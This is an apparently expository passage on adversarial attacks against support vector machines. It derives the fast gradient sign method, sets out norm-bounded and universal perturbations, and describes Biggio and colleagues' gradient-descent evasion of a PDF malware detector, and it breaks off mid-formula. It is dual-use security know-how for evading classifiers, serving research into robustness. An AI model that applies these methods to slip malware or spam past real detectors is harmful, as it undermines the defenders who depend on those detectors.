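# Gradient-based attacks on support vector machines and the fast gradient sign method

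## Support vector machines, input gradients and the fast gradient sign method

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into two classes. It computes a real number, the score, from the features of an input, and the sign of the score gives the class. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, gave the method roughly the form that common software still follows. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that SVMs later became a popular choice for spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors. Attackers in these settings have good reason to look for inputs that the model misclassifies.

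A gradient-based attack is a systematic way of finding such inputs. The attacker calculates how much the score would change if each feature changed slightly, then changes the features to push the score toward the wrong side of zero. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step and moves every feature by the same amount, up or down. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, December 2014) introduced it for neural networks. People were fooling classifiers with altered inputs well before that. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the practice to 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. It dates the gradient-based version to 2013, when two groups developed it independently.

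### The score and the margin

For an input x with n features, a linear SVM computes

g(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature value, and b is a constant. The predicted class is +1 if g(x) is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The points with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features and a flat hyperplane when there are more. Suppose w = (3, −4) and b = 1. The input (2, 1) then scores 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so it falls in class +1, and its distance from the boundary is the score divided by the length of w, or 3/5 = 0.6.

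The margin of an example is y g(x), the score multiplied by the true label y, which is +1 or −1. It is positive when the model classifies the example correctly and negative when it does not.

Many lines may separate two groups of training points. SVM training picks the one whose distance to the nearest training point is greatest, because a wide gap generally goes with fewer errors on new data. (Textbooks also call this gap the margin, but it is a distance that describes the classifier, whereas y g(x) describes one example and can be negative.) Doubling w and b together does not move the boundary, so a convention has to fix the scale. The usual one requires y g(x) ≥ 1 for every training example, with equality for the nearest. The nearest points then lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so maximizing the gap means minimizing ‖w‖².

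Real data seldom separate so cleanly. Cortes and Vapnik's answer was the soft margin, under which a training example may fall short of a margin of 1 but adds a cost in proportion to the shortfall. In the version now standard, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i g(x_i))

over w and b, with the sum running over the training examples. Each term max(0, 1 − y g(x)) is a hinge loss. It is zero once the margin reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that. With the weights above and a true label of +1, the input (2, 1) has margin 3 and loss 0. The input (0.5, 0.5) has margin 0.5, so the model classifies it correctly and it still costs 0.5. The input (0, 1) scores −3 and costs 4.

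The constant C sets how heavily shortfalls count against the width of the gap. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a low C gives a smooth decision surface, while a high C favors classifying every training example correctly. The hinge loss adds up shortfalls instead of counting errors, which keeps the problem convex and solvable. Cortes and Vapnik observed that finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is in general NP-complete, meaning that nobody has an efficient method for it.

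### Support vectors and kernels

The solution to this problem has a useful structure. The weight vector turns out to be a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, in which each α_i lies between 0 and C. Examples that sit safely beyond a margin of 1 get α_i = 0 and drop out. The ones that remain are the support vectors, here written s_i, and the score needs nothing else from the training set:

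g(x) = Σ α_i y_i (x·s_i) + b

Biggio and colleagues, in the 2014 chapter, use "support vector" only for examples exactly on the margin, with α_i strictly between 0 and C, and call those with α_i = C error vectors. The broader sense, which covers every training example with a non-zero α_i, is the one that matters to an attacker, since each of these examples contributes to the score and its slope.

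In this form the data enter only through dot products, which opens the way to curved boundaries. One could compute new features from the old ones, such as squares and products, and fit a flat boundary in the larger space. The trouble is size: Cortes and Vapnik note that a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 in 200 input features may call for a billion-dimensional space. A kernel k(x, s) avoids the expense by returning the dot product in the larger space directly from the original inputs. With two features, for example, (x·s)² equals the dot product of (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same expression in s, so squaring one number replaces building three new features for each input. The score becomes

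g(x) = Σ α_i y_i k(x, s_i) + b

and the linear SVM is the special case k(x, s) = x·s.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, s) = exp(−γ‖x − s‖²), causes most of the interesting behaviour under attack. It measures the similarity between x and s, which is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter γ (gamma) controls how fast it falls. At a distance of 1, the similarity is about 0.90 for γ = 0.1 and about 0.00005 for γ = 10. A large γ therefore limits each support vector's influence to nearby points, and the score approaches b far from all the support vectors.

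### Evasion, and which gradient it needs

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at test time so that a trained, fixed model misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds crafted examples to the training data so that training produces a worse model. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) carried out poisoning with a different kind of gradient from those used for evasion.

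*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which presents work from 2013, states evasion as an optimisation problem. With the malicious class labelled +1, the attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the input x with the lowest score g(x) within some maximum distance of x⁰. Any score below zero counts as a success, but the attacker pushes it as low as the distance allows so that the defender can't undo the evasion by shifting the decision threshold slightly. Szegedy and colleagues, also in 2013, instead searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. FGSM follows the first formulation, since it fixes the size of the change and then tries to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible.

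To solve such a problem with calculus, the attacker differentiates the score g(x) rather than the predicted label. The label is +1 on one side of the boundary and −1 on the other, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary, which gives the attacker no direction in which to move the input. The score usually has a nonzero gradient. The vector of its derivatives with respect to each feature, written ∇g(x), is called the input gradient. For a linear SVM, the input gradient is w. In the example above, raising the first feature by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by 0.04. For a kernel SVM, the input gradient is the same weighted sum as the score, with each kernel value replaced by the kernel's gradient with respect to x.

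That last step needs a differentiable kernel. The RBF and polynomial kernels are differentiable, but scikit-learn also accepts any Python function or a precomputed matrix of similarities between examples as the kernel, and these may have no formula to differentiate.

The word "gradient" more often refers to training than to attacks, and the two uses are easy to confuse. For an example with a margin below 1, the hinge loss is 1 − y(w·x + b). Its derivative is −y x with respect to the weights w and −y w with respect to the input x. Training by gradient descent keeps the data fixed and moves w in the direction opposite to −y x to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps w fixed and moves x in the direction of −y w to raise it. The attack does not depend on how the model was trained. Many SVM programs train by quadratic programming and never take a gradient step, but the resulting score still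 has a gradient with respect to the input.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model to compute ∇g(x) exactly. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and settings, and they justify this strong assumption as a way to test against the worst case. Computing the gradient requires somewhat less knowledge. For a linear SVM, w and b are enough. For a kernel SVM, the attacker needs the kernel and its parameters, the support vectors, their weights and b, all of which scikit-learn stores in the fitted model. The support vectors are training examples, so anyone who obtains a copy of an ordinary kernel SVM also obtains part of its training data.

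A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the input gradient by changing one feature at a time and measuring how the score changes, which takes many queries. If it returns only labels, the output is again a step function, and the attacker has to find the boundary by trial and error.

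In the evasion paper, Biggio and colleagues also describe a case between these two, which they call limited knowledge. The attacker knows which features the system extracts and what type of classifier it uses, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. She collects similar data, labels it with the target's answers if she can query the target, and trains a surrogate, a model that imitates the target and whose gradient she can compute. She then alters an input to fool the surrogate and relies on transfer, which means that the same input also fools the target. Vassilev and colleagues call this a gray-box attack.

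### Measuring the change

Any of these attacks would be trivial without a limit on how much the input may change, because the attacker could replace a malicious file with a harmless one. Nearly all the limits in the literature on SVMs and FGSM use one of three measures of distance, or norms. Suppose an attacker raises one feature by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of the change (0.3, −0.4) | Shape of the allowed region |
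|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | Diamond |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.5 | Disc |
| L-infinity | Largest change to any one feature | 0.4 | Square |

With a limit of 0.5, the change is too large in L1, exactly at the limit in L2 and well below it in L-infinity. The limit is called epsilon (ε), and its value means little without the norm. The gap between the L2 and L-infinity sizes also grows with the number of features. Moving each of n features by ε gives a change of size ε in L-infinity but ε√n in L2, so for a 28 by 28 pixel image, which has 784 features, the same change is 28 times as large in L2.

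The right norm depends on how hard a change is for the attacker to make or what an observer would notice. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore a change smaller than this in every pixel. This is a limit on the L-infinity norm of the change. A spammer might instead be limited by the number of words she can alter before the message stops making sense. Individual features can also have limits. Biggio and colleagues mention some that must stay between 0 and 1 and others that an attacker can only increase, and a step that breaks such a rule produces an input that cannot exist.

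### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a model with trained parameters θ on an input x with true label y. The attacker wants a change η, with no feature moving by more than ε, that makes J(θ, x + η, y) as large as possible. For a general model this is a hard problem, and FGSM replaces it with an easy one by treating the loss as a straight-line function near x:

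J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as linearising "around the current value of θ", which can mislead because the expansion is in x, with θ fixed at its trained value.

The first term on the right does not depend on η, so only the dot product matters. That product is a sum over features, each entry of η times the matching entry of the gradient, and the limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker can therefore settle every feature on its own. Where the gradient entry is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Where it is zero, the feature makes no difference and stays put. Together these choices give

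x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the L1 norm of the gradient.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient only because it limits the perturbation in the L-infinity norm. Suppose the loss gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and ε = 0.1. FGSM moves the input by (0.1, −0.1), for a predicted rise in loss of 0.08. Both features move by the same amount, although the first gradient entry is three times as large in magnitude as the second. Under an L2 limit of 0.1, the best step follows the gradient itself, about (0.095, −0.032), for a predicted rise of 0.063. Under an L1 limit of 0.1, the best step is (0.1, 0), which changes only the feature with the largest gradient entry, for a predicted rise of 0.06.

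The method is called fast because it needs only one gradient and one step. Its accuracy depends on how close to linear the loss is across the allowed region. On a linear classifier the step is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks are close enough to linear for it to work there too, because their designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Where the loss curves, the usual remedy is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

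Carrying the formula over to an SVM takes one more line. For two classes the usual losses depend on the input only through the margin y g(x), and they fall as the margin grows. Wherever such a loss has a slope at all, the chain rule gives sign(∇ₓJ) = −y sign(∇g(x)), and the step becomes

x′ = x − ε y sign(∇g(x))

so the particular loss drops out and the direction depends on the score alone. The proviso about slope matters for the hinge loss, which is flat wherever the margin exceeds 1. At an example that the SVM classifies with room to spare, the gradient of the hinge loss is zero, its sign is zero, and FGSM applied literally returns the input unchanged. An attacker who differentiates the score instead of the loss does not have this problem.

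## The sign step on a linear SVM

The input gradient of a linear SVM's score is the weight vector w at every point, so for an example with a margin below 1 the FGSM step becomes

x′ = x − ε y sign(w)

If the example is positive, each feature with a positive weight goes down by ε and each feature with a negative weight goes up by ε. If it is negative, the moves are the opposite. Features with zero weight stay where they are. Putting x′ into the score gives the new margin:

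y g(x′) = y g(x) − ε w·sign(w) = y g(x) − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. The margin falls by ε‖w‖₁ for every example, and the SVM misclassifies the altered input once this amount exceeds the original margin.

### The hinge-loss trap

FGSM applied directly to the hinge loss does not change an example with a margin above 1, which can make an SVM look more robust than it is. For example, a classifier with w = (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and b = −0.5 gives the positive example x = (1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3) a score of 2 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.3. Since y = +1, the margin is also 1.3. The hinge gradient is therefore zero, and a tester who relied on this attack would record the example as robust at every ε.

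Using −y g(x) as the loss fixes this. With ε = 0.4, the step now gives x′ = (0.6, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3). The new score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the SVM misclassifies the input. The score has fallen by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4.

The hinge loss at x′ is 1.1, so the loss rises inside the allowed region even though its gradient at x is zero. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved that the same change maximises both the hinge loss and the logistic loss of a linear classifier, and that under an L-infinity limit this change is −ε y sign(w). In their proof, the flat part of the hinge loss matters only for examples whose margin stays at 1 or more after this change. For those examples, the loss is zero throughout the allowed region, and no change within the limit could make the SVM misclassify them.

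The literal version can flip an example only if the margin is below both 1 and ε‖w‖₁, whereas the step based on the score needs only the second condition. The two versions therefore flip the same examples while ε‖w‖₁ is at most 1. Beyond that point, which is ε = 1/3.5 (about 0.286) with the weights above, the literal version misses every example with a margin between 1 and ε‖w‖₁, and the measured accuracy stops falling however large ε becomes. An accuracy curve that levels off well above zero as ε grows is therefore a reason to check which loss the attack differentiated. The extreme case is an SVM that separates its training data with every margin at 1 or more. Literal FGSM flips none of that data, except perhaps examples with a margin of exactly 1, where the hinge loss has a kink and the result depends on which slope the software uses.

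Attacks designed for SVMs tend to avoid the problem. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) describes the usual evasion attack as gradient descent on the score itself, without using a training loss. The logistic loss would also work, because its slope gets very small at large margins but never reaches zero.

### The worst case within the limit

Because the score is linear, the feature-by-feature argument behind FGSM holds exactly. Changing feature i by at most ε can lower the margin by at most ε|w_i|, so any change within the L-infinity limit can lower it by at most ε‖w‖₁. The sign step achieves this maximum. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses the same result to analyse linear classifiers.

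This makes a linear SVM unusually easy to evaluate. It classifies an example correctly under every attack of size ε exactly when the example's margin is above ε‖w‖₁. Anyone who has the weights and the test margins can plot accuracy under attack against ε without constructing any altered inputs, and no other attack under the same limit can lower that curve. For a neural network, by contrast, a better attack may succeed where one has failed.

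*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), which defines an SVM trained to keep its margins under the worst L-infinity change, writes the attack with a subgradient of ‖w‖₁ in place of sign(w). The two are equal wherever a weight is non-zero. Where a weight is zero, the subgradient can take any value from −1 to 1, and the choice doesn't matter because changing that feature does not affect the score. In the example above, the attacker could have changed the fourth feature to any value between 0 and 0.7 with the same result.

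Many features also have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 for the brightness of a pixel, and a sign step can overshoot it. The usual fix is to clip the result, setting any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. Clipping keeps the attack optimal. The range and the limit confine each feature to an interval from the larger of 0 and x_i − ε to the smaller of 1 and x_i + ε. The score is linear in each feature, so its worst value lies at one end of the interval, and the clipped step moves the feature to that end. With ε = 0.6 in the example, the unclipped step raises the second feature to 1.1 and lowers the score to −0.8. Clipping brings that feature back to 1 and the score to −0.7, the lowest score of any permitted input.

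The same reasoning covers any rule that applies to each feature separately. For instance, if the attacker can only increase a feature, she does so when that lowers the margin and otherwise leaves it alone. The reasoning does not cover rules that tie features together, such as a fixed total, or an L2 limit, because clipping one feature under an L2 limit frees length that the attacker could have used on other features.

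Repeating the step does not strengthen the attack. The gradient at x′ is the same as at x, so a second step moves the features further in the same direction, and projection onto the allowed region returns the point to x′. PGD with steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.4 takes four steps to reach the point that FGSM reaches in one, and then stays there. Starting PGD from a random point in the region changes the path and the final values of the zero-weight features, but not the final score.

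All of this assumes that PGD differentiates the score. If PGD differentiates the hinge loss instead, then like FGSM it cannot move an example that starts with a margin above 1, because the gradient there is zero. A random start helps only if it brings the margin below 1, where the gradient is non-zero and the attack proceeds normally.

### The smallest change in each norm

An attacker may prefer to ask for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, answered this for linear classifiers as one part of an attack on neural networks. Under the L2 norm, the shortest route is the straight line perpendicular to the boundary, so the change is

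r = −g(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. They also extended the formula to other norms. In each case the smallest size is |g(x)| divided by the dual norm of w, which is the largest shift in w·η that a change η of size 1 can produce. The dual norm is ‖w‖₁ for an L-infinity limit and ‖w‖₂ for an L2 limit. For an L1 limit it is ‖w‖∞, the largest absolute weight.

The running example has a score of 1.3, and its three dual norms are 3.5, 2.291 and 2. The smallest changes that bring the score to zero are these:

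| Norm kept smallest | Change to x | L-infinity size | L2 size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.371, 0.371, −0.371, 0) | **0.371** | 0.643 | 1.114 |
| L2 | (−0.495, 0.248, −0.124, 0) | 0.495 | **0.567** | 0.867 |
| L1 | (−0.65, 0, 0, 0) | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.65** |

As with a fixed limit, the norm determines which features move, because it determines how much each movement adds to the size of the perturbation. Under L-infinity, once one feature has moved by 0.371, the others can move just as far without increasing the size. Under L1, a unit of movement adds the same amount in any feature, so the attacker gains the most by moving the first, where a unit shifts the score by 2. Under L2, each feature adds the square of its movement to the squared norm, so spreading the change across features keeps the perturbation smaller.

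Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a general formula for this. For an Lp norm with p above 1, each feature moves in proportion to |w_i| raised to the power q − 1, where q = p/(p − 1). For L2 the exponent is 1, so the moves are proportional to the weights. As p grows towards infinity, the exponent falls to 0 and the moves become equal in size. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change concentrates on the feature with the largest absolute weight. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) works out this last case and shows that if several features tie for the largest absolute weight, the attacker can divide the change among them in any proportion.

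Each change in the table brings the score only to zero, which still counts as class +1 under the convention used here, so the attacker has to go slightly further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02, which would bring the score in the example to −0.026.

In the table, both changes end at the boundary, but the L-infinity change is about 13 percent longer in L2 than the shortest L2 change. The gap widens when the weights are more uneven. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used L2 length to compare their attack with FGSM on neural networks. That measure puts a sign step at a disadvantage even on a linear classifier, where the step is exact for the L-infinity norm.

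### How the effect grows with the number of features

The attack becomes worrying when a model has hundreds of features rather than four. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n features and an average weight magnitude of m, the sign step shifts the score by ε m n, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε regardless of n. For an image of 784 pixels with an average weight magnitude of 0.05, moving each pixel by 0.1 shifts the score by 3.92, almost four times the margin of 1 used in SVM training. Lecture notes from MIT make the same argument with a linear regression model.

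Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of its effects cancel. If every weight in that image model has size 0.05 and each pixel goes up or down by 0.1 at random, the shift in the score averages zero and its typical size is ε‖w‖₂, or 0.14. The sign step shifts the score 28 times as much. A classifier can therefore handle noisy images well and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of each small change.

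However, ε m n grows in proportion to n only if the average weight stays the same size. Suppose someone enlarges an image by replacing each pixel with four copies, and divides each weight equally among them. The score is the same as before. There are four times as many features, but each weight is a quarter of the size, so ‖w‖₁ is unchanged and the attacker can't shift the score any further than before.

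Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised a similar objection to Goodfellow and colleagues' account in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that linear behaviour "is not sufficient to cause adversarial examples" and built a toy problem to show this. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images per class separated the two classes perfectly, and they found no adversarial examples for it.

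The formula for the sign step explains why. If the right half has k pixels, the ideal SVM gives each of them a weight of 2/k, gives the left half no weight and sets b = −1. Black images score −1 and white images +1. The L1 norm of the weights is 2 for any k, so an attacker needs an ε above 0.5 to change the classification. At ε = 0.5, the right half is mid-grey, halfway between the two classes.

Tanay and Griffin concede that their problem is "very artificial", but it shows that many features and a linear score are not enough by themselves to make a classifier vulnerable. Vulnerability depends on the ratio of an example's margin to ‖w‖₁, which is the L-infinity distance from the example to the boundary. High dimension increases vulnerability when a classifier relies on many weak features, because ‖w‖₁ is then large compared with the margins. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument shows how this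 can happen, but it can't be used to predict which data it will happen for.

### Logistic regression on 3s and 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues also measured the effect on logistic regression, a linear classifier, which they trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixel images. The model got 1.6 percent of the digits wrong. After a sign step with ε = 0.25 in L-infinity, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, it got 99 percent wrong.

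A quarter of the brightness range is a large change for a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits. The attack raises some pixels and lowers others by the same amount, depending on the signs of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a human observer would not readily connect the resulting pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

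Logistic regression uses a linear score, as a linear SVM does, but trains it with the loss log(1 + exp(−y g(x))). This loss also falls as the margin grows, so the sign step is the worst case for it too, as it is for any linear classifier with such a loss. The choice of loss affects the weights that training produces, but not the best attack once those weights are fixed.

The attack is also exact on linear SVMs, but the 99 percent figure applies only to the weights it was measured with. Under those weights, 99 percent of the digits had a margin below 0.25‖w‖₁. An SVM trained on the same digits would have different weights and therefore different margins.

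SVM training maximises the L2 gap between the classes, which does not necessarily make the model more resistant to the sign step. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have an L2 norm of 1, so an example with a margin of 1 lies at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary in either case. But their L1 norms are 1 and 2, so the sign step needs an ε of 1 to reach the boundary with the first vector and only 0.5 with the second. Ordinary SVM training does not favour the first vector over the second, but training against the worst L-infinity change does, as a later section explains.

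In their derivation, Goodfellow and colleagues write the sign of the loss gradient as −sign(w), which is correct only for examples with y = +1. For examples with y = −1 it is sign(w), so an attacker who used −sign(w) on them would increase their margins.

### One change for a whole class, or for every input

In the formula x′ = x − ε y sign(w), the change depends on the label and the weights but not on x. Every positive example gets the same change, and every negative example gets the opposite change. An attacker who knows the weights can compute both in advance and add the right one to each input.

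Su, Li and Cui (2022), in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out this idea for linear SVMs under the L2 norm. For a single input, their smallest change is the perpendicular one, −g(x) w / ‖w‖₂², plus a small extra amount to get past the boundary. For a whole class, they fix a maximum L2 length ξ and ask for the one change that flips as many of its members as possible. The answer for inputs that the SVM assigns to class +1 is

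r = −ξ w / ‖w‖₂

and for inputs in class −1 it is the same vector with a plus sign. The change flips every member of the class that lies closer than ξ to the boundary. Its L-infinity counterpart is the sign step.

These formulas use the predicted class, while FGSM uses the true label, so they differ on inputs that the SVM already misclassifies. FGSM pushes those inputs further into the wrong class, while Su and colleagues' change pushes them towards the right one. Su and colleagues therefore measure success by the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes, which is not the same as the error rate.

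A single change r applied to every input can fool a linear SVM on at most one predicted class. Adding r shifts every input's score by the same amount, w·r. If this shift is negative, positive inputs can cross the boundary, but negative inputs only move further from it. If it is positive, the reverse happens. The fooling rate therefore cannot exceed the share of inputs in the larger predicted class. When ξ is large enough to carry a whole class across the boundary, the best choice is to target the larger one.

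Su and colleagues keep to this choice when they calculate the fooling rate at a given ξ, assuming that the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution. The choice can be wrong when the change is small. Suppose 60 percent of inputs belong to class +1 and all lie more than 2 units from the boundary, while the other 40 percent lie within 1 unit. A change of length 1 aimed at the larger class flips no inputs, while one aimed at the smaller class flips every input in that class.

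They tested the formulas on two pairs of classes. The first was 0s against 1s in MNIST, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. The second was dogs against trucks in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 features each. This pair had 3,891 training images and 803 test images.

| | MNIST, 0 against 1 | CIFAR-10, dog against truck |
|---|---|---|
| Average L2 length of an image | 8.79 | 30.45 |
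| Average L2 length of the change for a single image | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| Fooling rate of one change for all images | 53.66% at L2 length 3 | 52.93% at L2 length 0.5 |
| Time to train the SVM | 1.37 s | 53.49 s |
| Average time to compute the change for a single image | 0.0005 s | 0.03 s |

Fooling rates just above one half are close to the maximum for a single change applied to both classes. The MNIST test set has 1,135 ones among its 2,115 zeros and ones, or 53.66 percent, so the change appears to have flipped essentially every 1 and no 0s, which is the most any single change could do. This limit does not apply to a change computed for one class alone, as when an attacker only wants trucks to be classified as dogs and does not need dogs to be misclassified.

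If a change of length 0.13 on CIFAR-10 is spread evenly over 3,072 features, each moves by about 0.0023, which is less than one step on an 8-bit brightness scale. Rounding to ordinary pixel values would erase part of this change, so a real attacker would have to make it somewhat larger. Su and colleagues suggest that the changes on CIFAR-10 are harder to see because the images have more features. That may be partly why, but the two experiments also differ in the kind of image, the size of the training set and the difficulty of the task. A linear boundary between dogs and trucks probably runs much closer to the images than one between 0s and 1s.

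## Gradient descent against a PDF malware detector, 2013

One step is enough against a linear SVM because the input gradient is the same everywhere. With a nonlinear kernel, the gradient changes from point to point, so an attacker who moves far has to recompute it. Biggio and colleagues used this repeated-step approach in 2013, the year before FGSM appeared, and tested it on SVMs and neural networks trained to detect malicious PDF files. Their attack descends the score g(x) rather than the hinge loss, so a zero hinge-loss gradient doesn't stop it.

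The method grew out of a tool for interpreting classifiers. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2001), Golland asked how to make an input look more like the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible. She trained an RBF classifier on the shape of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in MRI scans of schizophrenia patients and healthy controls. The directions she calculated showed which differences in shape the classifier relied on.

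Golland's definition works in the kernel's larger feature space, where the score depends only on how far a point lies along the weight vector. She therefore treated movement perpendicular to this vector as irrelevant and looked for the small input change that causes the least of it. For the linear and RBF kernels, this change follows the input gradient. For polynomial kernels of degree 2 or more, it generally does not, and finding the change requires solving an eigenvector problem at every input. An attacker who stays within her distance limit has no reason to avoid perpendicular movement, and Biggio and colleagues follow the gradient for every kernel.

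### The input gradient of each kernel

The input gradient of a kernel SVM is, as noted earlier, a weighted sum of kernel gradients:

∇g(x) = Σ α_i y_i ∇k(x, s_i)

For three common kernels, the kernel gradients are these:

| Kernel | k(x, s) | Gradient with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·s | s |
| Polynomial of degree p | (x·s + c)^p | p (x·s + c)^(p−1) s |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖x − s‖²) | −2γ exp(−γ‖x − s‖²) (x − s) |

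Raising feature j of x by a small amount raises x·s by s_j times that amount, which gives the linear row. The polynomial and RBF rows follow from the chain rule. For the RBF row, the derivative of −γ‖x − s‖² is −2γ(x − s), and the derivative of an exponential is itself.

For the linear kernel, the sum is w, as before. For a polynomial kernel, each support vector still contributes a multiple of itself, but the multiple depends on x.

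The RBF gradient has a more intuitive reading. The attacker of a malicious input moves against the gradient, and each support vector contributes this to her movement:

2γ α_i y_i k(x, s_i) (x − s_i)

The vector x − s_i points from the support vector to the input. The term pushes the input away from a malicious support vector (y_i = +1) and pulls it toward a benign one (y_i = −1). The strength of this effect depends on the distance multiplied by the similarity. It is zero when the input coincides with the support vector, greatest at a distance of 1/√(2γ), and near zero far away.

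Suppose γ = 0.5 and b = 0, with a malicious support vector at (0, 0), a benign one at (2, 0) and α = 1 for both. A malicious input at (0.5, 0.5) has a similarity of 0.779 to the malicious support vector and 0.287 to the benign one, so its score is 0.492. The malicious support vector pushes the input by (0.389, 0.389) and the benign one pulls it by (0.430, −0.143), for a total of (0.819, 0.246). A step of length 0.5 in this direction moves the input to (0.979, 0.644) and lowers the score to 0.021. The total at the new point is (0.986, 0.013), so a second step of length 0.5 changes almost only the first feature and lowers the score to about −0.44. FGSM would have raised both features equally in the first step.

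Computing each gradient requires one kernel value and one weighted vector per support vector. With m support vectors and n features, that takes on the order of m × n multiplications, about as many as computing the score. The PDF experiment had 500 training files and roughly 100 features, so one gradient took at most about 50,000 multiplications, which is trivial for a computer. For a linear SVM, the attacker calculates w once and reuses it.

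Biggio and colleagues assume that the score is differentiable almost everywhere. At an isolated kink, the attacker can use a subgradient, any slope between the slopes on either side. If the kernel has no useful slope, for instance because it compares inputs by a set of rules, they suggest searching with the density term described below, but they do not test this idea.

### The descent

The attack starts from a malicious input x⁰ and repeats four operations:

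1. Calculate the gradient at the current point and divide it by its length.
2. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is further than the limit d_max from x⁰, project it back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Stop when the score no longer falls by more than a small tolerance.

The division in the first operation gives every step the same length, however steep the slope is. The stopping rule printed in the paper ends the attack when the new value minus the old one is below a small positive number. Any decrease satisfies that condition, so the attack would stop after the first step that lowers the score. The rule in the list is presumably the intended one.

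Many features in security applications are whole numbers or yes/no values, and a gradient step would usually produce values in between. In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues change one feature at a time, choosing the one with the largest gradient entry among those the attacker can move in the direction that lowers the score. If the score is curved, changing a feature by a whole unit may raise it, so they skip any feature for which that happens. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes a similar procedure, which tries the features with the largest gradient entries one at a time and keeps the altered input with the lowest objective value.

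Apart from the choice of norm, Biggio and colleagues' attack is close to what researchers now call projected gradient descent (PGD). It recomputes the gradient after each step and continues past the decision boundary, because the attacker wants an input that the classifier accepts with high confidence. FGSM makes its whole allowed change in one step, so it can't correct its direction if the gradient changes along the way.

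An attack that takes more steps is not always stronger. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes PGD as much stronger than FGSM, but *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD with small steps was weaker than FGSM on a phishing dataset and a network-traffic dataset. The gap closed once the step size reached 0.05. A likely reason is that a fixed number of very small steps ends before the input reaches the limit on how much it can be changed.

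### The density term

A low score is a reliable sign of evasion only in regions where the classifier had training data. Elsewhere the training data barely constrain the score, and descent can fail in two ways. It may stop in a flat region where the score is still positive. If the attacker is using a surrogate, it may also reach a region where the surrogate's score is negative but the target's is not.

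Evasion is easier when the decision boundary encloses the malicious class, because the attacker can leave that region in almost any direction. If the boundary encloses the benign class instead, she has to get inside it, and a path that merely leads away from known malware can miss it.

Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards similarity to known benign inputs. The attacker now minimises

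F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, x_i)/h)

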